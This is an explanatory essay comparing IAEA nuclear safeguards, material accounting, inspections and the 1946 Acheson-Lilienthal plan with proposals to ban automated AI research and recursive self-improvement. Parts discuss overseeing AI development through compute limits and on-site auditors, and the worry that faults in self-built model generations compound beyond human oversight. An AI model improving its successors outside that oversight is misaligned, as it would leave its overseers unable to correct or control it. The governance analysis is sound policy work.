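# Nuclear fuel-cycle safeguards as a model for banning AI self-improvement

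## What is being compared: making bomb material and automating AI research

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Its main agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has been in force since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states keep their promises under it. The inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium, because a bomb needs one of these metals in a form not found in nature, and only a few industrial processes produce it. Governments that watch those processes can hope to discover a weapons programme before it produces a weapon.

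By 2026 several legislators, campaigners and researchers wanted to govern artificial intelligence in a similar way. Their aim was to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody had yet built. Some proposals would ban superintelligence itself. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill for the US Congress, propose prison terms of up to 20 years for anyone who breaks the ban, a penalty they liken to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other proposals would step in earlier, at automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and train AI systems. For example, Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reported that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist.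 The case for acting at this earlier point relies on the nuclear precedent, so it matters how closely automating AI research resembles making bomb material.

### Making the material for a bomb

Uranium comes out of the ground as a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in mass. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) on the fuel cycle, 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, fuels reactors and can go into weapons. Uranium-235 is scarce even though uranium is about a hundred times more common than silver, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *The nuclear fuel cycle*.

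The fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that turns ore into reactor fuel and deals with the fuel afterwards. A mill concentrates the mined ore into yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The next step is enrichment, in which operators feed the gas into centrifuges. These cylinders spin so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many of them and pass the richer gas from each stage to the next. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and loads them into fuel rods, which go to a reactor and, once spent, into a storage pool.

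Almost no plutonium exists in nature, but some forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel along with intensely radioactive waste until reprocessing separates it chemically. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to recycle the plutonium and leftover uranium as new fuel, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that mining fresh uranium is cheaper and easier.

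The Center judges that the hardest step for a would-be proliferator is collecting enough fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. The history of the first bombs supports this, since the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the material, and far less on the laboratory that designed the weapons. A state that has the material has finished the slowest and most conspicuous part of the work.

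The difficulty for governments is that nuclear power needs some of the same plants as bomb-making. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapon designers want something near 90 percent, and an operator can reach the higher level by sending the gas through more stages of the same kind of machine. Reprocessing, the chemistry that recovers plutonium for fuel, also recovers it for weapons. The Center stresses that no step in the cycle is by itself evidence of an intention to build weapons, but it singles out enrichment and reprocessing as the two most threatening, because a country that masters either one could later produce fissile material. Diplomats call these the sensitive steps, a label that marks them for attention but does not make them illegal.

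### Building a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its makers work in a loop, rather than along a line from ore to fuel rod. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides this loop into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. Researchers decide what to work on, design experiments, build the code and datasets, run the training, analyse the results and communicate them, and what they learn feeds the next decision. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, using enormous quantities of data. Researchers test many candidate improvements and put the successful ones into a large training run. Belfield (2025) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this run takes months and a large fraction of a company's computing power. Researchers then evaluate what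 the model can do and how it might do harm.

AI systems now work in every one of these phases, though unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, gives the fullest account of the division of labour. People at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can hand Claude a loosely specified engineering problem and leave it to find the method. On a well-specified experiment, Claude matches or outperforms skilled researchers. One of the company's standing tests gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025 the model of the day made the code about 3 times faster; by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real speed-ups in training.)

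AI is less proven at choosing what to work on than at doing the work. In an experiment of April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the human's 64 percent of the time. When the human's move had been strong, the models did better in only about 20 percent of cases. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" able to do tasks that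 would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

### Degrees of self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the worry about automated research to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". In recursive self-improvement, as this is now called, AI systems build better successors, which build better successors in turn, with little human work. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a whole laboratory of people, AI agents and computers can improve recursively, not only a program that rewrites its own code, provided that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The fact that AI does a growing share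 of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

Some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any use of AI that helps improve models, and others only to AI that improves them fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the same article that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban based on the broad definition would therefore forbid ordinary practice, while a ban based on the strict one would forbid something no company has yet achieved.

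Anthropic describes three possible futures, which also serve as degrees of automation. In the mildest, the trend stalls because more computing power and data don't produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the intermediate future, AI does most of the research, while people still set the directions and judge the results. In the most extreme, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors while people oversee and verify.

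The gap between the last two is wider than it may look. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If people keep 5 percent of the work, choosing directions, and AI does the rest instantly, the whole runs at most 20 times faster, because the human part takes as long as before. If AI takes over that part too, this limit disappears, and the speed depends on the supply of compute, the chips that train and run AI. Anthropic also worries that in this future, small faults in a model's behaviour could compound as each generation builds the next.

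Anthropic thinks the intermediate future is the most likely. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa interpreted the company's figures on AI-written code as a sign of a helpful tool, not a great leap. Counts of code are weak evidence, but the evaluation group METR has since produced something stronger. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the figure, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from publication. The estimate is evidence against a stall, but it has little bearing on whether AI will ever choose its own research directions well, which full recursion would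 require.

### The proposed correspondence

People who apply the nuclear model to AI usually have some version of the following pairs in mind.

| Nuclear | AI | Reason for the pairing | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Superintelligence | The end product to prevent | Whether it is near, how dangerous it is, how to define it |
| Enrichment (or reprocessing) | Automated AI research | The activity that brings the end product within reach | Whether large training runs are the better match |
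| Uranium | Compute | A physical input that authorities can count | Whether chips are as easy to detect, and as necessary throughout |
| IAEA inspector | Auditor in an AI company | An outsider who checks | What the auditor could see, and to whom the auditor reports |

The enrichment row matters most for a ban, and it is the least settled. Belfield proposes AI versions of the IAEA and the NPT that focus on training runs, because these need huge, visible data centres, with extra scrutiny above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations). But much of automated AI research consists of writing code and trying out ideas, and a company could do a lot of it without a record-sized run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes FLOP limits on training and a separate legal prohibition on research that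 advances toward superintelligence. Whichever activity is compared with enrichment, the match is imperfect, because a better model helps its makers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not help anyone design a better centrifuge.

Compute only partly fits the uranium row. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports two standard reservations. Chips emit no detectable radiation, and releasing a model's trained weights spreads the capability in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel. Chips are also arguably more like centrifuges than uranium, because they can be reused, while uranium ends up inside the bomb. In favour of the pairing, Belfield notes that one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, fewer than make any of the controlled nuclear goods.

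In the weapon row, a bomb is a single-purpose military device whose effects everyone had seen by August 1945. Hatz finds that critics of the analogy repeatedly point out that there is no such agreement about AI. The definition also varies. Sanders and Casar would count a system that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than far exceeding it. In the auditor row, there is less disagreement about whether to let outsiders in at all. Khanna's bill would station independent auditors inside every frontier company, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already proposed on-site inspectors, according to Brakel (2026), in *Statement*, a response for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. However, Khanna's auditors would report to an American agency, while the IAEA's inspectors report to an international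 one.

### What the nuclear treaty permits

The NPT does not ban enrichment for nuclear power. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible AI treaty, describes the NPT's bargain, in which the nuclear-armed states keep their weapons and the others agree not to acquire any in return for the use of nuclear power. Safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, are meant to check that the material stays in peaceful use.

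A ban on automated AI research would therefore go further than the nuclear safeguards its supporters cite as a model. Some proposals stop short of a permanent ban. Khanna's would last until guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity, so it could turn into a licence. Brakel asks governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the nuclear precedent for taking the dangerous activity out of national control altogether, since it would have given an international organisation a monopoly on it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

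There are three views on the comparison. The first is to prohibit automating AI research, as Scher and colleagues would. The second is to permit it under inspection, roughly as the NPT treats enrichment. Belfield's scheme of risk assessments and data-centre audits leans this way, though it concerns training. The third rejects the nuclear model, on the ground that software leaves inspectors too little to find or that rivals would never keep to a deal. These views differ on four questions: what an inspector could see inside an AI company, where to draw the line between a coding assistant and a system that designs its own successor, how fast a party that had obeyed the rules could cross that line, and whether governments would enforce it against their rivals and their own companies.

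## How IAEA safeguards work

The NPT lets a country enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel if it allows inspectors to check where the material goes. Inspectors compare the quantities a state reports with the quantities they can count and measure themselves, and the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state once a year. Inspectors cannot measure a government's intentions. For its first few decades, the agency checked almost exclusively material that states had declared. It began to look systematically for undeclared material only after 1991, when it discovered how much Iraq had hidden.

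### What a state agrees to

Article III of the NPT obliges every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. A state that signs a comprehensive agreement on these terms accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, anywhere under its control. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. The nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of facilities from which the IAEA picks some to inspect.

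According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the state must list all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it must report every change, such as an import, a shipment between plants or the formation of plutonium in a reactor, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. It must also describe the design of each nuclear plant, starting as soon as it decides to build one, which gives the IAEA time to plan where to put its instruments. Most of these requirements do not apply to mines and mills, because under the 1972 terms the full procedures apply only once the uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment.

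Plant operators record these figures, a national authority collects them and reports them to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, and IAEA inspectors then verify them independently. The host government may reject an inspector the IAEA proposes.

### How much material, and how soon

Nobody can account for every gram of nuclear material in a large plant, so the IAEA has to decide which losses matter. It measures them against the significant quantity, the approximate amount that could be enough to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium it is the amount containing 75 kilograms, because a state would have to enrich the material further and would lose some of the uranium-235 in the process.

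These figures allow for losses in processing and manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough, so the 8-kilogram figure is a planning unit, not the minimum needed for a bomb.

Timing matters as much as quantity. If a state takes plutonium from a store, inspectors need to find out while other governments can still react. The IAEA therefore estimates each material's conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. It uses these estimates to set its goals for how quickly to detect a loss.

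| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal; 1 to 3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted) | 3 to 12 months | One year |

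According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Estimates of conversion time pessimistically assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, rehearsed the process with dummy material, and finished and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Detection and conversion times match only loosely when conversion is fastest. A state holding plutonium metal could finish the plutonium parts in ten days, and a monthly inspection might come after that. The IAEA may accept even longer intervals between inspections in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities.

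### Keeping the accounts

To detect losses of nuclear material, the IAEA uses material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. A reactor may form one such area, and a large plant may contain several. If a process step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors can rely on measurements at its boundary instead of examining the machinery closely.

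Typically once a year, the operator takes stock and closes the account:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 310 and measures 388 at the end of the year. According to its records, it should have 390, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. The difference may be due to dust in the ducts, a weighing error, a clerk's mistake or theft.

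In a reactor or a store, where the material sits in countable objects such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the amount recorded and the amount found should be exactly zero, and any other result requires an investigation. Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas rarely reach zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors have to judge whether the discrepancy is bigger than error can explain. In the 1970s the IAEA settled on values for the error to expect when an operator closes the account, as a share of the material: 0.2 percent for enrichment plants, 0.5 percent for plutonium fuel plants, 1 percent for plutonium in reprocessing and 25 percent for separate waste stores.

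At a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate, an uncertainty of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. That is one standard deviation, the typical size of a discrepancy when no plutonium has been taken. The IAEA generally sets the alarm threshold to give a false alarm in only about 1 percent of cases, which here means about 186 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 1.3 percent, barely higher than if nobody had taken anything. A thief would have to take enough for about 23 bombs for the chance to reach 50 percent. A modern plant may measure better than the old standard assumes, but an error of 0.2 percent would still be two significant quantities.

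Closing the account more often helps. In a single month the same plant handles about 670 kilograms, and 1 percent of that is less than 7 kilograms. The sudden loss of 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm about 13 percent of the time, which is ten times better but still poor. Frequent balances also require the operator to estimate how much plutonium is in the pipes and tanks, because the operator cannot empty them every month. Some errors also do not average out, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high. Weighing again will not correct them, so small losses month after month can stay within the error.

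A state could hide a diversion by passing off the loss as measurement error, or by overstating the amount discarded as waste so that the books balance. It could also falsify the stock figures, or borrow material from another plant while inspectors are present. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting several plants at nearly the same time.

Despite its weaknesses, accounting gives inspectors an advantage they would lack with most other technologies. Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium the way they can copy a computer file, so a kilogram that has left one place must be in another.

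### Checking the accounts on site

Inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although they may make some visits without warning. They compare the plant's accounting records with the state's reports and then measure the material. Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so inspectors can estimate the plutonium in a closed container by detecting neutrons that arrive together. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue light, which inspectors can view through a device held above the pool to distinguish real fuel assemblies from dummies. When they need more precision, they take samples for analysis at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria.

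Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. If a store holds *N* containers and a thief would have to tamper with at least *D* of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Take a store with 200 cans of 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A thief who empties cans needs four. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty can, inspectors have to check 88, and for a 50 percent chance, 32. A more careful thief might remove 40 grams from each of the 200 cans. Every can is then short, so three are more than enough to examine, but the inspectors would have to detect a 2 percent shortfall, which calls for much more precise measurement. For this reason the IAEA combines quick tests on many items with exact ones on a few.

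The 1972 terms limit how much time inspectors may spend at a site and where they may go. A reactor may receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant handling plutonium, the annual limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the quantity in kilograms, so the 8-tonne plant above could receive about 2,700 person-days, or roughly nine inspectors working full-time for a year. Routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed with the state in advance. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less, they can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is enriching beyond the declared level, under arrangements that protect the design of the machines.

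### What seals, cameras and process monitoring add

The long gaps between visits would be a serious weakness if inspectors had to start afresh each time, so they use seals and cameras to keep earlier measurements valid. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal. If the seal is intact at the next visit, and nobody has broken into the container by another route, the inspector does not need to measure the contents again. Some seals are simple numbered devices on a wire. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre, logs each opening and, where the state allows, can send its record to the IAEA. Cameras cover places where objects move, such as the pond beside a reactor. Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. It lets them rely on one good measurement for months, but any error in the initial measurement also stays in the record.

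Process monitoring lets the IAEA check what a plant is doing as well as what it holds. At reactors that refuel while running, radiation detectors count the spent fuel bundles as they come out. At research reactors, instruments measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water so that the IAEA can calculate the reactor's power. If the power does not fit the declared operation, the operator may have been irradiating undeclared uranium to make plutonium. Inspectors would not find this in the plant's accounting records.

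This equipment is useful only if nobody can feed it false data. The IAEA examines its devices for weaknesses before using them, authenticates and encrypts the data, and looks for signs of tampering. A broken seal does not prove theft, so the material has to be measured again to find out whether any is missing. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications.

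### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the research reactor fuel and found the accounts in order.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provided. Within months, IAEA inspectors uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods. The most advanced used calutrons, machines with huge magnets that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and most experts considered obsolete. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph lorries carrying calutron parts away. Iraq had also worked on centrifuges and on the design of a nuclear weapon. Some of the secret work had taken place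 at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors had been visiting before the war.

The accounts had balanced because the secret programme ran largely on uranium that had never appeared in them. More precise scales would have made no difference. In principle the IAEA was not confined to declared material, since the 1972 terms cover all the material in a state's peaceful activities, and they provide for "special inspections" at other places. But the agency needed grounds to ask for one and the state's agreement to go beyond the usual places. It did not have much information from which to form a suspicion. (North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.)

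Material accounting did protect against one route to a weapon. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking, until bombing stopped it in January 1991. If the plan had gone ahead, inspectors would have found the fuel missing at their next visit, though possibly after Iraq had used it. The IAEA's timeliness goals are meant to prevent such late detection.

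Safeguards specialists treat 1991 as a turning point, and Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) end one stage of their history of the system and its professional culture in that year. The episode is also directly relevant to proposals to govern AI by auditing known companies or registered data centres, because an audit of declared sites can show that the declarations are correct but not that they are complete.

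### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to help it check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures fell within the agency's existing powers. Others needed further consent from states, so in 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540). A state brings the protocol into force alongside its safeguards agreement, but the NPT does not require it to do so.

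Under the protocol a state declares much more than its nuclear material. It must report:

- research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved;
- uranium mines and concentration plants;
- the buildings on each nuclear site and what they are for;
- the manufacture of certain nuclear-related equipment, and exports of it.

A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, buildings, staff and uranium. The wider declarations give analysts more information to check against trade records, scientific papers or satellite images, and so more chances to detect a hidden programme. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua.

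The protocol also widened inspectors' access. They may ask to see any place on a nuclear site to check that it contains no undeclared material, and they may go to other declared locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They may also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not declared. The usual notice is 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting.

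These rights fall well short of letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The protocol forbids the IAEA from checking declarations mechanically or systematically, so each visit needs a purpose. The state can ask for "managed access" to protect, for example, trade secrets or information that would help someone else make a bomb, as long as inspectors can still resolve their question. If the state cannot let inspectors into an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, such as access to a neighbouring location.

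Environmental sampling works because nuclear processes leave traces that are very hard to remove. When uranium gas leaks from an enrichment plant, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny particles, which settle on walls, pipes and clothing. An inspector wipes a surface with very clean cotton cloth while at least one other person assists. Before entering, they also swipe their own hands and clothes so that the laboratory can recognise contamination they brought with them.

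The laboratory can dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average make-up of the uranium in it, but this may hide a few highly enriched particles among many natural ones. Analysts therefore also examine single particles, about a thousandth of a millimetre across. In one method, they expose the particles to neutrons, which makes those containing fissile material leave tracks on a detector, and then measure the isotopes in each. In another, they knock atoms off a particle with a beam of ions and sort the atoms by mass. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, a single particle at 60 percent requires an explanation.

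The particles may have an innocent source, such as second-hand equipment that carried them from the country that first used it. They also do not show how much material anyone made. Inspectors have to know where to wipe for samples. The protocol provides for sampling over a wide area, which might help find a plant at an unknown location, but only after the Board has approved the procedures. Sampling is therefore much better for testing a suspicion about a place than for raising one. The IAEA can also take samples at declared plants under an ordinary comprehensive agreement, and the protocol extended sampling to places outside those plants.

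As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, 144 of which also had the Additional Protocol in force. Guinea and Somalia brought the protocol into force in 2026, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), so at least 146 states now have it.

### What the IAEA could conclude in 2025 and 2026

Each year a group of IAEA analysts reviews all the information the agency holds about a state: the state's declarations, inspection results, open sources and information from other governments. Internal committees review the findings, and the Director General reports the conclusions to the Board. The agency offers these conclusions as judgements that give credible assurance, not as proof.

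The strength of the IAEA's conclusion about a state depends on the state's agreements. For a state with both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It must first have found no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Without the protocol, the conclusion covers only the state's declared material. Once the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion, it can reduce some routine inspections, which gives governments a practical reason to accept the extra scrutiny.

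In its statement for 2024, published in 2025, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. For another 92 states, it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 61 had the protocol but were still under evaluation, and 31 did not have it. The conclusion covered only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. The agency could not draw a conclusion for three states that had no agreement in force.

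The IAEA also drew no conclusion about states that still have an old version of the small quantities protocol, which spares countries with very little nuclear material most of the usual procedures. The old text restricts verification so much that the IAEA no longer believes it can draw one. The Board decided in 2005 to replace the text, but some governments have still not made the change.

The report for 2025, which went to the Board in June 2026, left the number of broader conclusions at 75, with 63 more states under evaluation, according to the European Union. The agency could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, where the war prevented it from verifying some material, though it found nothing there to suggest proliferation. The most serious gap was in Iran, where the IAEA could reach no conclusion about previously declared material at several plants and could not verify the stock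 of highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

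## The case for prohibiting the activity rather than the end product

Under the NPT, governments run enrichment and reprocessing plants and the IAEA sends inspectors to watch. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for controlling atomic energy, rejected this arrangement more than twenty years before the treaty adopted it. The report concluded that inspectors could not stop rival nations from cheating if those nations owned the dangerous plants. Its reasoning is the best starting point for arguing that governments should prohibit automated AI research now instead of waiting to prohibit superintelligence.

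### The argument of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position on atomic energy at the United Nations. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

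The consultants first considered a scheme in which nations would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. For example, a treaty might let a nation run a plutonium-producing reactor for heat and power but forbid it to put the plutonium in a bomb. They concluded that no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion. Each nation would have material for a weapon close at hand and would suspect its rivals of cheating, so the prohibition itself would encourage secret evasion.

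*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations and giving them to an international Atomic Development Authority. The report used uranium mining to explain the advantage. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine still has to discover what the uranium is for. If only the authority may mine it, anyone else's mine is a violation as soon as it opens. The report calls this a "red light", since nobody has to wait for evidence of misuse or work out what a government intends.

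The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material, and turning it into a weapon. Four activities failed the test:

- prospecting for uranium, mining it and refining it;
- enrichment;
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that separate it;
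- research on atomic explosives.

They left everything else open to nations and companies. They considered radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors clearly safe. Power reactors were a marginal case, acceptable under light supervision if they used "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with something that makes it useless in a bomb until a chemical or industrial plant removes it. The consultants called such a reactor safe because they estimated that a government that seized its fuel might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

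The consultants did not expect the line between safe and dangerous activities to last, and wrote that "it will not stay fixed". Denaturing, for example, works for uranium, since modern low-enriched fuel is uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238, but it works much less well for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium of the kind that power reactors produce. The consultants had foreseen that such discoveries might move the line, which was one reason they wanted the authority to build reactors and do research itself. They argued that an agency with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise a new danger, and that good scientists would not want to work for it.

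### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift and certain penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had treated a violation mainly as a warning that gave other nations time to act. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system of control was working, which the consultants had also allowed.

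Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that banned making and using atomic weapons. Governments would destroy existing bombs within three months and punish their own violators. This was close to the bare promise that the consultants had judged hopeless. The American plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and give up its veto while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb. Neither government would take the first risk. On 31 December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked it in the Security Council and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

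The plan's failure is evidence of how much sovereignty it demanded, but it doesn't test the consultants' main claim, that inspecting national plants cannot work. The NPT's record is better evidence, and it is mixed. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than one would expect if inspection gave no security. But North Korea let inspectors watch its spent fuel for eight years, expelled them in December 2002 and then extracted plutonium for weapons from the same fuel. The consultants overstated their case, but they were right that a nation that owns the plant keeps the option of using it for weapons.

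### The same argument about AI

Campaigners and researchers who want to prohibit automated AI research make several separate points, which combine into an argument like that of 1946:

1. There is no agreed test for superintelligence.
2. A test that only a finished system can fail would come too late.
3. Automated AI research is the expected route to superintelligence, and it is already visible.
4. Governments should therefore draw the line at automated AI research.

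There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and definitions differ widely. Sanders and Casar set the bar at human-level performance, while Scher and colleagues require a system that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) adds the ability to overpower a country's security institutions. A regulator could not easily apply any of these definitions to a model still in training.

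This does not make a ban on the end product pointless. The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon either, though everyone knew what one was. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence itself. He thinks they could enforce the ban because advanced AI needs a large and traceable industry of chip factories and data centres, which he compares to the process needed to make nuclear weapons. But officials enforcing his ban would be monitoring activities that come before superintelligence, and would still have to decide which of them to permit. Choosing between the two kinds of ban partly means choosing whether to settle that question in the treaty or later.

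A ban on the end product can come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so governments should set conservative limits in advance. They add that once a dangerous model exists, controlling training is no longer enough, because someone can do harm just by running it. A finished bomb is different because it does nothing until someone uses it, and a government can dismantle it before then, as South Africa did with the six it had built.

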